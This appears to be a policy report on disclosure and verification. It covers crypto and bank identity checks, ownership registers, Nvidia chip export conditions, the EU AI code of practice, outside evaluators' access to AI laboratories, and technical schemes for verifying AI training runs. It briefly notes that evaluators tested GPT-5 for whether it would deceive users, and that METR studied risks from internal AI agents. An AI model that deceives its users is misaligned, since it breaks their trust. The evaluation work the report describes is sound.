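Purchases of Monero fell by 80 per cent. Monero and Dash lost more trade than the other coins in the comparison, which fits the idea that people who cared most about privacy left first. The price of Bitcoin was steady when identity checks began, so a falling market does not readily explain the drop.

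Some criminals did use ShapeShift. The operators of WannaCry, a program that locked victims' computers for ransom, converted their takings into Monero there. Yousaf and colleagues also traced 853 transactions, about 0.03 per cent of the trades, to addresses on a public list of Ethereum scams, and undiscovered crime must have added more. But most of the users who left were not criminals, unless most of ShapeShift's users were. In 2021 ShapeShift dropped the identity checks and began sending trades through decentralised exchanges, which are programs that let people trade without a company holding the money.

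Binance, the largest crypto exchange, made identity checks compulsory for all users in August 2021 (The Block's *Binance enforces mandatory KYC on all users amid mounting regulatory pressure* (2021)). Its chief executive, Changpeng Zhao, said in November 2021 that Binance had lost only 3 per cent of its users, according to the crypto news site ForkLog. The Paypers' *Trade app Binance loses most users over KYC implementation* suggests the opposite in its headline and cites a company manager who put the lost revenue in the billions of dollars. No independent count settles the matter, and Binance's own figures deserve caution because it pleaded guilty in 2023 to American charges over its money-laundering controls.

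If Zhao's figure is roughly right, the difference from ShapeShift makes sense, because Binance offered a huge market that customers could not easily find elsewhere. ShapeShift's main attraction was that customers could trade without identifying themselves, so the checks added a transparency cost and removed much of the reason to use it.

### Who can read the answers

Under the Common Reporting Standard (CRS), a saver's data goes to tax authorities, which face limits on using it for anything but tax. In a public register, business rivals and kidnappers can read the same entries as tax inspectors.

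In 2018 the EU told its members to let anyone look up a company's *beneficial owners*, the people who ultimately own or control it. The owner of a Luxembourg property company objected that this would expose his family to kidnapping and extortion. On 22 November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the requirement, ruling that general public access interfered with privacy and data protection more than was strictly necessary. Police, tax authorities and banks kept their access to the registers, and the judges accepted that journalists and anti-corruption groups could have a legitimate interest in the data. Luxembourg and the Netherlands closed their registers to the public within days. A 2024 EU law provides for access by people with a legitimate interest, but Parrinello describes public access as rolled back in many European countries.

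The loss of public access mattered because journalists had used Luxembourg's open register in 2021 to trace the owners of thousands of companies. But entries in a public register can be false. Findley and colleagues mention a British entry for a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven". Britain began making company directors and owners verify their identities in November 2025.

The American register of company owners was never public. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required companies to report their owners to the Treasury, which could share the data with law enforcement and, with a customer's consent, banks. Supporters wanted to expose the abuse of shell companies, according to Leddy in *Domestic entities off the hook for beneficial ownership reporting under final rule*. Reporting began in January 2024. An interim rule exempted American companies in March 2025, according to Weber and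 Issar (2026) in *FinCEN Finalizes Rule Limiting Ownership Reporting Requirements to Foreign Filers*.

The Treasury made the exemption permanent in August 2026 and said it would delete what Americans had already filed (U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026)). Foreign companies registered to do business in the United States must still name their foreign owners. The law firm Butler Snow cautions that domestic companies may not be exempt for good, because the statute remains in force.

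Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent justified the change by citing the burden on millions of law-abiding business owners. Limiting who could see the information had addressed the kind of objection that succeeded in Europe, but it did not reduce the paperwork. The exemption also lets a foreigner who does not want to be named avoid the remaining rule by forming a new company in Delaware instead of registering an existing foreign one.

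### When losing customers is the aim

Know-your-customer rules are meant to drive away some customers, such as drug traffickers, so the number of people who leave cannot show by itself that a rule has failed. It also matters who left and whether they moved somewhere with less oversight. Those who succeed in hiding their money still face drawbacks. Money in a London flat is harder to spend than money in a bank, and a company structure carries yearly fees. Each added drawback makes hiding worthwhile for fewer people, which may be why the Danish exchange recovered so much even though many ways around it stayed open.

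FATCA and the CRS collect similar data but leave savers with different alternatives. A foreign bank could refuse FATCA only by giving up part of its American income, so Americans had few banks outside the system to move to. A European could avoid the CRS by using a bank in New York, because the United States has not joined. American membership would close the largest gap in the CRS. Parrinello also proposes that banks report every account they hold instead of passing the duty to intermediaries, and argues that this would cost them little because they already collect most of the information to prevent money laundering.

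Havens do not necessarily compete to have the laxest rules. Many people expected them to in the 1990s, but Findley and colleagues point out that international pressure got nearly every country to pass rules against money laundering. Getting agents to follow the rules was harder. In countries where agents don't follow them, customers mainly learn from a new law which agents to avoid.

Limiting who sees the data reassures honest customers more than tax evaders. An owner who fears kidnappers has little reason to hide from a tax office that keeps its files secure, but a tax evader fears the tax office itself. A government that wants tax data can therefore keep it from the public and still deter evasion nearly as well.

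De-risking can't be defended that way, because it turns away people who were willing to disclose and so catches nobody. EU law gives legal residents a right to a basic bank account, which forces banks to serve some customers they would rather avoid. However, this right covers only consumers, and the Americans who told GAO about closed accounts included business owners.

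## Disclosure conditions that AI firms and governments have accepted or refused

Advanced computing, like money, passes through a few intermediaries. Nvidia designs most of the chips that developers use to train AI models, and a few cloud companies rent them out at scale. Governments have started to attach disclosure conditions to both the chips and the cloud services. AI developers have also had to decide how much to show European regulators and outside evaluators. These arrangements are the most direct evidence of how AI companies and governments respond to requests for disclosure.

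### The H20 and the fear of hidden trackers

The H20 was a weakened chip that Nvidia made for China to meet American export limits. The US government blocked its sale in April 2025 and agreed in July to allow sales again. On 31 July, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain possible *back doors* (hidden ways for an outsider to get into the chip) and to submit supporting documents. The regulator cited American lawmakers who wanted location tracking in advanced chips and American experts who, it said, considered tracking and remote shutdown mature technologies.

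The lawmakers' bill was then two months old and had not become law. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reports that eight members of Congress from both parties wanted chip makers to include technology that verifies a chip's location before exporting it. No public evidence shows that the H20 contained a tracker, but the proposal alone gave Beijing a reason, or an excuse, to distrust a chip already on sale.

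The suspicion had some basis. In August 2025 Reuters reported that American authorities had secretly placed trackers in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers. The trackers targeted particular shipments and were not part of the chips, but their use makes it harder to believe denials of other secret monitoring. UNSCOM left later inspectors with a similar credibility problem.

Nvidia said publicly that its chips had no back doors, kill switches or spyware. To prove this, it would have had to open its hardware designs and control software to a government that wants Chinese companies to replace Nvidia. China's request for documents was therefore a disclosure condition too, with a high transparency cost for the company. Chinese officials later discouraged purchases of the H20, especially for government work.

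### Selling the H200

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip, if the US government received 25 per cent of the revenue. The Commerce Department set the terms in January 2026. An independent American laboratory would test the chips, and China could receive at most half as many as American customers bought. Chinese buyers had to show that they had adequate security procedures and would not use the chips for military purposes.

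Reuters reported that Chinese customs officials had told import agents in January that the chips were not permitted. In February, it reported that Nvidia had not accepted the customer checks the U.S. government proposed. Nvidia replied that such checks were not the real problem and that the conditions as a whole had to be commercially practical.

Beijing relented somewhat in the summer. It planned to let leading AI companies buy limited numbers of Nvidia H200 chips, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total, if they stated how many they wanted and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). On 14 July, Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" so far (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026)). ByteDance and Tencent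 took the first deliveries, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

James (2026) reported in August, in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, that each company's American licence was understood to cover up to 100,000 chips. Most of the chips had to stay outside mainland China. According to Tom's Hardware, this meant keeping them in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them.

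A Chinese company had to answer to Washington about security and military use, and also explain to Beijing why it needed foreign chips. By the summer, Beijing's decision mattered more, because two licences for 100,000 chips each would have used up the entire total it was reportedly considering for all Chinese companies.

American officials were not always strict about the checks either. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler pressed staff to approve sales faster, citing three people with knowledge of the matter. As with the Saudi nuclear agreement, a supplier that wants the sale may demand less than it could.

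### Secrecy or industrial policy?

China could be resisting Nvidia chips because it fears what they might reveal or because it wants to create demand for Chinese ones. Better protection for secrets would help only with the fear. China would behave somewhat differently under each motive.

| What Beijing did | If it feared back doors | If it was protecting Chinese chip makers |
|---|---|---|
| Questioned Nvidia soon after the tracking bill appeared | Expected | Possible, as a pretext |
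| Discouraged government use in particular | Expected | Less expected, since commercial buyers are the larger market |
| Limited the number of H200s and asked companies to justify orders | Less expected, because a limit on numbers does not make any one chip safer | Expected |
| Relaxed its H200 policy in mid-2026, when the tracking bill was further advanced than in 2025 | Hard to explain | Expected if Chinese chips were in short supply |

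The last row is the strongest evidence that tracking was not Beijing's main concern. If it had been, progress on the bill should have made Beijing more cautious. Analysts cited in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) thought Beijing wanted to ease a temporary bottleneck in training AI models while still aiming for self-sufficiency. Bessent's November remark that Chinese buyers had ordered few H200s also fits this explanation.

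Industrial policy probably explains most of China's limits on Nvidia's H200, while security worries better explain its advice against using foreign chips in government systems. It is unclear how much each contributed, because officials who want to favour domestic chips also benefit from publicising security fears. If Congress requires tracking and Beijing then rejects tracked chips while still importing older ones without tracking, there will be much stronger evidence that tracking itself deters China from buying.

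Chinese companies had different priorities from their government. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reports that in November Chinese AI companies were trying to rent Nvidia computing power abroad before Washington could restrict it. They evidently still wanted the chips, even if a foreign data-centre operator would know who they were and roughly how much computing power they used.

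### Location checks on exported chips

The Chip Security Act, the bill that alarmed Beijing, has moved slowly since 2025 despite broad support. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on 26 March 2026 (The Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*). Chairman Brian Mast said that a country exporting advanced chips needs confidence that the chips will not reach the Chinese military (House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026)).

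In June the bill's sponsor, Bill Huizenga, proposed adding a version to the annual defence bill. The text in Huizenga (2026), *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced data-centre chips sent abroad. Commerce could choose among several methods:

- Auditors visit the buyer's approved site from time to time and count the chips.
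- An American company or another trusted body that controls the chips signs periodic statements that all of them are accounted for.
- The chip exchanges signals with a trusted server at a known place, which helps to confirm where it is.

An auditor sees the inside of the building, while the signals need to reveal only a location. The department could also keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it, which the United States could use as a list of targets.

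Huizenga's text tries to limit other burdens. It does not direct Commerce to require hardware changes, kill switches, or features that stop a chip working outside a permitted area. It also exempts chips inside the United States. That exemption makes sense in a law against smuggling, but it would be a serious obstacle in an agreement with China, which would presumably expect American data centres to accept the same checks.

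### Objections from chip makers

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives had privately reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", but never put it in writing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises the interview, notes that Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm his account.

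Other evidence supports Foster. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that favours the bill, says that prototypes already run on Nvidia's H100 chips. It also quotes Nvidia calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop". In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. Nvidia was thus willing to help owners collect location data for themselves while its trade association opposed a duty to produce such data for the US government, so who receives the data seems to matter more than the technology.

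The trade groups' better argument is that foreign governments that distrust tracked chips may buy from someone else, and Washington would then lose both the sales and the information. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes this as a possible exodus from American technology at a time when the administration wants other countries to depend on it.

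For now, a buyer that needs thousands of leading chips has few alternatives to American designs, and China wants to keep much of its own output. That could change as Chinese production grows. Huizenga's text allows for this by letting Commerce waive the disclosure requirements if they unduly burden American competitiveness and enough foreign chips without such checks are on the market.

The text would also require the Commerce Department to consider whether to relax export limits for countries whose chips carry the checks. If it did, disclosure would give buyers access to better chips, rather than only adding a burden to chips they could already get.

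Meanwhile, the proposed duties have become weaker. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), Rehman, who has no legal training, compares the original bill with the version the committee passed in March. The deadline for basic checks had grown from 180 days to a year, and stronger checks might take about four years. Rehman suspects industry pressure. The text also refers to "periodic" audits without requiring surprise visits, so a smuggler could bring chips back before the auditors came. The March version required the final rule to make someone tell Commerce when a check failed to confirm that a chip was where it should be, but Huizenga's June version made this optional.

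Congress showed more interest in November 2026 after reports of a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a businesswoman whom American authorities suspect of spying for China. Beijing denies that she is a spy. The bill was still pending on 3 December, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). One advocate gave at least a couple of the current chip measures up to a 65 per cent chance of passing.

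Foreign buyers also have to consider what a later Congress might add. Foster plans to propose that owners need a licence to operate advanced chips, and a system would verify the licence before a chip could connect. That would be much closer to the remote control that Beijing complained about in 2025. Buyers expect to use a chip for years, so a promise that this year's law requires no kill switch only partly reassures them.

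### Customer checks for rented chips

Companies can rent chips by the hour instead of importing them. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that cloud companies identify customers who use enough computing power to train the most advanced models, and report high-risk ones to the government. The rule would leave most customers alone because very few need that much. It would also be more precise than an export ban, since a government could cut off one customer without cutting off a whole country, and a provider can stop a rental but cannot take back a chip it has sold.

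The Commerce Department proposed a broader rule in January 2024. It would have required American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of every foreign customer and to report any who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks.

Cloud companies and their trade associations objected to the cost and to collecting more personal data about customers who would never train a large model. They also warned that foreign customers would move to providers outside the United States. The financial record suggests that this worry is reasonable where customers have an unchecked alternative, as ShapeShift's users did. But a developer that needs ten thousand advanced chips cannot change providers as easily as a small website can. A rule limited to very large customers, as Egan and Heim suggested, would have avoided most of these objections.

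Foreign customers were already worried about American access to their data. Under a 2018 law, American authorities can require American cloud companies to hand over data stored abroad. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never reach American authorities without French approval. Identity checks would give foreign customers more reason to prefer a local provider.

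The proposal was not yet final in January 2025, when Trump revoked the Biden order behind its AI reporting duty. The identity checks kept their legal basis because they rested on an order from Trump's first term. By November 2026, lawmakers were pressing for the Remote Access Security Act, which Reuters says would give Commerce tools to stop Chinese companies from using Nvidia chips in rented overseas data centres. The bill is meant to deny access rather than require disclosure, although providers would still have to know their customers to enforce it.

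Customer checks are only as reliable as the companies that perform them. The businesswoman in the November scandal had been an executive at Megaspeed, an Nvidia partner that the US government suspects of helping China obtain restricted chips. If the suspicion is right, asking Megaspeed to vouch for its customers would have been of little use, as it was with some Isle of Man intermediaries.

### Data centres that accept American terms

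The United States has also offered data-centre operators easier access to chips in exchange for disclosure. In October 2024 it extended its *validated end user* scheme to data centres abroad. Approved operators could import chips without a licence for each shipment. In return they would disclose their owners, customers and security arrangements, report regularly, and allow American officials to visit.

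The scheme had little time to show results. In January 2025 the Biden administration made it part of a much larger system of worldwide chip limits, which the Trump administration abandoned in May. Operators could not tell how long the scheme's benefits would last, so low uptake would be weak evidence that they disliked the disclosure conditions.

In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales to G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia, each for the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips. Both companies had to meet security and reporting requirements. Humain thus accepted American reporting terms for chips, although Saudi Arabia refuses the IAEA's Additional Protocol for its nuclear programme.

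The comparison has limits, since a company's reports on commercial data centres do not expose a possible weapons option. Saudi Arabia also had several possible suppliers of reactors, while nobody else could have supplied Humain with comparable chips in such quantities.

### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, and developers of the most powerful ones to assess and reduce serious risks. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code that shows how to meet these duties. It has three chapters:

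| Chapter | What a developer commits to | Main recipients of information |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Keeping records on how it built the model and what the model can do | The Commission's AI Office on request, and companies that build on the model |
| Copyright | A policy for respecting copyright, including when collecting training data from websites | Rights holders, who can read a summary and complain |
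| Safety and security (most powerful models only) | A risk framework, a report on each model, outside evaluations in many cases, and reports of serious incidents | The AI Office |

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It criticised the rest as harmful to innovation and called the copyright provisions an overreach.

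xAI's choice is surprising if secrecy is the main concern, because the chapter it accepted asks for some of the most sensitive information. Those reports go to one regulator with a duty of confidentiality. Commitments on copyright help outsiders who may sue, and AI developers were already facing many lawsuits over training data. The pattern fits legal liability better than fear of stolen secrets, although xAI may also just have objected to the rules themselves. The same is true of Meta, whose stated complaint was about the extent of its duties.

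Neither company could avoid all disclosure by refusing. The Act still requires the documentation and a public summary of training data, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models in August 2026. A company that does not sign has to show by other means that it complies, and the Commission warned that such companies might face more questions. Signing offered a simpler relationship with the regulator, which most large Western developers thought worthwhile. No leading Chinese developer was among the original signatories.

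Meta and xAI had both already accepted a lighter commitment at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, when they and 14 other companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu, agreed to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. The companies could withhold sensitive commercial information if the harm from releasing it would outweigh the public benefit, and no one could fine them for disclosing too little.

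### Evaluators inside the laboratories

AI developers have shown outside evaluators far more than they publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* says the company has supported independent testing before release since GPT-4, which came out in 2023. Outside groups' tests of GPT-5 included whether the model would deceive its users, help with laboratory work or carry out cyberattacks.

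Early tests of this kind mostly involved a model that was about to go on sale, but in February and March 2026 the American nonprofit evaluator METR studied the risks from AI agents that developers were using internally. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Developers guard this text closely because competitors can use it to train their own models.

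The companies also supplied non-public information and approved what METR could disclose. To keep redactions from misleading readers, METR stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where its report said otherwise. Readers have to trust METR's judgement, but they learn whether important information is missing without learning what it is.

METR used a similar method to review an Anthropic report on the risks of automated research. It read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, saw a draft of an internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR tried to mark each conclusion that depended on non-public evidence.

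Both companies then offered more lasting access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to examiners who work inside a bank. OpenAI announced agreements covering four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
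| Who gets in | Six METR staff; other evaluators get less access | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| What they can see | Much of what an employee can | What each agreement covers |
| Can the company block a report? | No | Assessors publish independently |
| Redaction | Narrow redactions only | Confidential information |
| Delay | No general veto over publication | The company can request one |

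How companies interpret "narrow" and "confidential" will matter. A company could describe almost anything about an unreleased model as confidential, and a delay of a few months can make a finding useless when developers release new models several times a year. A statement about redactions like METR's would be useful in every such agreement because it makes it harder for a company to remove an important finding unnoticed.

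Meta evidently cared less about how much information it disclosed than about what the recipient could do with it. Less than a year after refusing to sign the European code, it gave METR its internal models, and METR probably saw things that the code would never have required Meta to reveal. But METR cannot fine Meta, Meta approved what went into the report, and the exercise had an end date.

### What the accepted arrangements share

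G42, Humain and the Chinese buyers of the H200 answered a foreign government's questions because they wanted chips that they could not easily get elsewhere. METR could offer the American laboratories nothing comparable, though they gained credibility and perhaps some protection against stricter laws. They could accept disclosure mainly because the terms kept the transparency cost low. They chose the evaluator, signed a contract with it, limited what it could publish and could decline to renew.

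The refusals are less uniform. Beijing's limits on Nvidia stem largely from industrial policy, Meta and xAI objected to legal duties, and cloud companies worried about losing customers. Fear that a recipient would steal secrets was seldom the main public reason. That fear may be more common than these cases suggest, because nobody has yet asked an AI laboratory to give a rival government access, the disclosure most likely to provoke it.

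Giving access to an evaluator that a company chooses in its own country is a far lighter demand than admitting a rival government's inspectors. METR does not train competing models, and a company can sue it in an American court for breach of contract. Chinese inspectors at an American laboratory would report to a government that sponsors the laboratory's competitors and might use the inspectors' findings in a conflict. The laboratory could not choose the inspectors, and it would have little hope of compensation if they leaked something. American inspectors in a Chinese data centre would raise the same problems for Beijing.

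American developers have let Britain's AI Security Institute test models before release since 2024, so they will sometimes give a foreign government's evaluators access. But Britain is an ally, the tests are voluntary, and the developers can withhold their most valuable information. The US government has not had to decide whether a hostile state's inspectors could see the same models, and it could refuse them even if every developer agreed.

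## Technical ways to show compliance without showing secrets

A government that would turn away a rival's inspectors might accept a check that reveals only whether a developer followed a rule. Engineers have proposed several such checks for AI data centres, though most are still designs or small prototypes. They are hard to develop because the evidence of a large training run passes through the same machines as the secrets they must protect.

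### What a compute inspection exposes

According to Daley, a monitor trying to confirm the size of a training run might ask about chip stocks, the links between chips, their hours of use, network traffic and the workload itself. Each answer also reveals information beyond the run's size.

| What a verifier might ask to see | Why it matters for the rule | What else it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips | A site with few chips would need a very long time for a large run | How much computing a state could mobilise in a crisis |
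| Links between chips | Well-connected chips can train one large model efficiently | Bottlenecks in the cluster's design |
| Hours of use and outages | Undeclared work leaves hours unexplained | How often the developer experiments, and how reliable the country's computing is |
| Workload and network traffic | The declared run should match what the chips did | Training methods, data and the model itself |
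| Customers | A tenant may be training a model | Which companies and agencies, including military ones, depend on the site |

Stealing a large model means copying hundreds of gigabytes of data, but a single name on a customer list may be enough to reveal a military programme. A check that makes it impossible to steal a model can therefore still leak facts that matter to a government.

### How inspectors tried to check warheads

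Nuclear inspectors have worked on a smaller version of this problem for decades. The 1987 missile treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked similar from outside. The missiles carried different warheads, so inspectors told them apart with an instrument that measured neutrons, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). A rough reading was enough because the instrument only had to distinguish two known types.

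Confirming that a container holds a real warhead requires a more detailed measurement, which would also show how the warhead is built. One solution is an *information barrier*, a closed box that holds the detector and a computer and shows inspectors only a pass or a fail. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, June 2026), a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, describes two such devices. CIVET ran jointly written software on simple hardware that both sides could inspect. TRIS used custom electronics to analyse a compressed radiation reading. In August 2000, American scientists at Los Alamos demonstrated another barrier to Russian visitors, using a real weapon component.

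No treaty has used an information barrier to authenticate warheads. The inspector worries that a device built by the host will pass anything, while the host worries that one built by the inspector will keep a hidden copy of the measurement. Cankaya reports that after three decades researchers have not produced electronics that both sides can trust, apart from extremely simple circuits.

In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to compare warheads without electronics. Neutrons pass through a warhead that both sides accept as genuine and through the item under test, and detectors behind each one count them. Suppose 300 neutrons would reach a certain detector behind a genuine warhead. The host secretly preloads that detector with 700 counts, so it ends at 1,000. The host preloads every other detector to reach 1,000 as well, so the inspector sees the same count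 everywhere and learns nothing about the design. If the item is a fake, some detectors end above or below 1,000.

A cheating host could load one set of detectors to suit the fake, so the inspector chooses at random which set goes behind which object. The cheating host then has a one-in-two chance of going undetected in each round, and about a 3 per cent chance over five rounds.

In a 2016 test by Goldston, Glaser and two colleagues, the method detected differences between arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes. They did not test it on a warhead. A treaty would also need a reference warhead that both sides believed was genuine, perhaps one that inspectors had picked from a deployed missile.

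An inspector can compare a warhead with others of the same type, but every large training run is different, so there is no reference run to compare it with. The AI proposals mostly rely on repeating part of the calculation instead. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, concludes that the foreseeable problems could become no worse than those nuclear arms control has managed, but only if governments first develop secure, affordable hardware checks that protect privacy.

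### One honest training run

Suppose an agreement requires developers to declare every training run above 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the EU's AI Act treats a model as a possible systemic risk. An honest developer declares a run of 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, the figures that *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) gives for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. If each chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second, the run takes 67 days and 26.4 million chip-hours.

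The verifier, which may be a rival government, has to find out whether the developer described the run accurately, whether the developer's other chips were doing what it claims, and whether anyone has an undeclared data centre. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that draws on 18 expert interviews, divides the problem in much the same way. The table shows how the main methods apply to the honest run.

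| Method | What the developer supplies | What the verifier learns | What still leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting and seals | Access to the building | How many chips there are, and of what type | Layout, security and anything else visitors notice |
| Location checks | Signed replies from each chip | Roughly where each chip is | A list of sites, and when chips are switched on |
| Network monitors | A copy of the traffic, which stays on site | Digital fingerprints of the traffic | Roughly how much data moved, and when |
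| Recomputed sample | Selected records, in a sealed room | Whether the sample matches the declaration | A little through deliberate faults, or a great deal if someone breaches the room |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Proofs about selected steps | Whether each statement is true | Whatever the statement itself gives away, and its timing |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Access to staff, and legal protection for them | What staff choose to tell | Potentially anything they know |

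### Counting chips and confirming where they are

Counting chips is the only technical check that could begin immediately. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how inspectors would visit the data centre, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. At eight chips to a server, the honest run occupies 2,048 servers, which a small team could probably count in a few days without slowing the run. Seals help show whether someone has opened a server, but Cankaya doubts that seals alone can stop a capable state and would add guards or sensors to watch the equipment.

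Counting chips does not show what they are doing. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections of chips that are not supposed to train large models. A group of 128 chips could have fast links within the group and a slow link to everything else. The slow link would carry the text of a chatbot's answers but not the far larger volumes of data that chips exchange while training a model together. The verifier could then rule out the use of those chips in a large training run without seeing any code or customer data. But the owner could not use them for legitimate large training runs either.

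Location checks could replace some visits. A server sends a chip an unpredictable message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within two milliseconds must come from within about 200 kilometres. Delays along the route can make a chip appear farther away than it is, but never closer. Several servers in different places can narrow the area. The method adds almost no computing work, and its American advocates point to existing prototypes. However, anyone who extracts the key can answer from somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart think chips probably need better protection against tampering before a treaty could depend on their replies.

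Nvidia's recent Hopper and Blackwell chips also support *confidential computing*, which keeps data in a protected area of the chip and lets an outsider confirm that approved code is processing it. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, reports that the nonprofit OpenMined used this kind of technology in a demonstration with Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic. All the parties could inspect the code before it ran on their private data. Harack thinks this could work at scale today for commercial models. But its designers did not build it to withstand a great power, and Harack warns against relying on it if the United States or China tried hard to break it.

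The origin of the chip is another problem. China already suspects that Nvidia's chips contain back doors, and Nvidia's promise that they report accurately would not reassure it. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by altering the chemical treatment of its silicon, a change that is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a new chip designed for verification would take six to ten years to develop and install.

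### Recording the traffic and repeating a sample

Cankaya's design tries to avoid any chip that both sides have to trust. It relies on *hashes*, short strings that a computer calculates from a piece of data. Changing the data changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the hash to the data. A developer that hands over a hash has therefore committed itself to a record without showing it. The honest run would go through these steps:

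1. A glass splitter copies the light in the fibres that connect the cluster to the outside world. A simple monitoring device turns the copied traffic into hashes.
2. The developer's equipment forwards the hashes to the verifier at irregular intervals, to erase any message hidden in their timing. Each side receives a copy and checks that the other has not altered anything.
3. The developer keeps the original data, or the means to reproduce it, with a list of what each stretch of traffic was.
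4. The verifier later picks some of the hashes at random. The developer must feed the matching data into a sealed room inside its own data centre.
5. Three small groups of computers in the room repeat the calculation separately. The developer's side trusts one group, the verifier trusts another, and a third party supplies the last.
6. If all three agree, the room releases a minimal answer, such as a list of the hashes it checked. If they disagree, nothing leaves and an investigation begins.

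Both sides still have to inspect the splitters and the one-way links, but these contain no computing logic that could hide a program. A splitter can be as simple as two strands of glass fused together.

The verifier needs surprisingly few checks. If a fraction p of the records is false and the verifier checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

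A verifier who makes 300 checks has a 95 per cent chance of finding a false record if 1 per cent of the records are false. If only 0.1 per cent are false, the same chance requires 3,000 checks. These figures do not depend on the total number of records.

The rule in the example allows even fewer checks. To hide a second run of 10²⁵ operations inside the declared one, a developer would have to falsify about 26 per cent of its records, and ten checks would catch this 95 per cent of the time. But the forbidden amount is fixed, so it becomes a smaller share of the total as the regime covers more computing. Across 100 clusters of this size, the same hidden run would be 0.26 per cent of the total, and the verifier would need about 1,140 checks for the same chance of catching it.

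These calculations assume that a check always exposes a false record. But computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the order of the arithmetic, so a repeated calculation may not match exactly, and a cheat could blame the mismatch on rounding. Cankaya argues in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) that a finished model's output can be reproduced to the last digit if the developer records a few details, including the type of chip, the software versions and how many requests the chips processed together. Training is harder to repeat exactly, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the slowdown from making it repeatable at 1.6 to 8.2 per cent, which would add 1 to 5.5 days to the honest run.

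Some mismatches will still be accidents, such as when a cosmic ray flips a bit in a chip's memory. The agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every fault as cheating, but excusing every fault would let cheats pass off violations as accidents. Cankaya wants the parties to test the system for typical errors and agree beforehand on how an investigation would end, but does not specify the procedure.

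Cankaya's target is for the verification equipment to cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. If H100s cost $30,000 each, the honest run uses about $490 million worth, so the equipment should cost less than $49 million and ideally less than $5 million. Nobody has built the whole system. Stock exchanges already use network taps to record their traffic, but the AI version also needs a filter against hidden messages, which nobody has built in fixed circuitry. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) sets out a design for the tap, but not for guarding the building or repeating the calculations.

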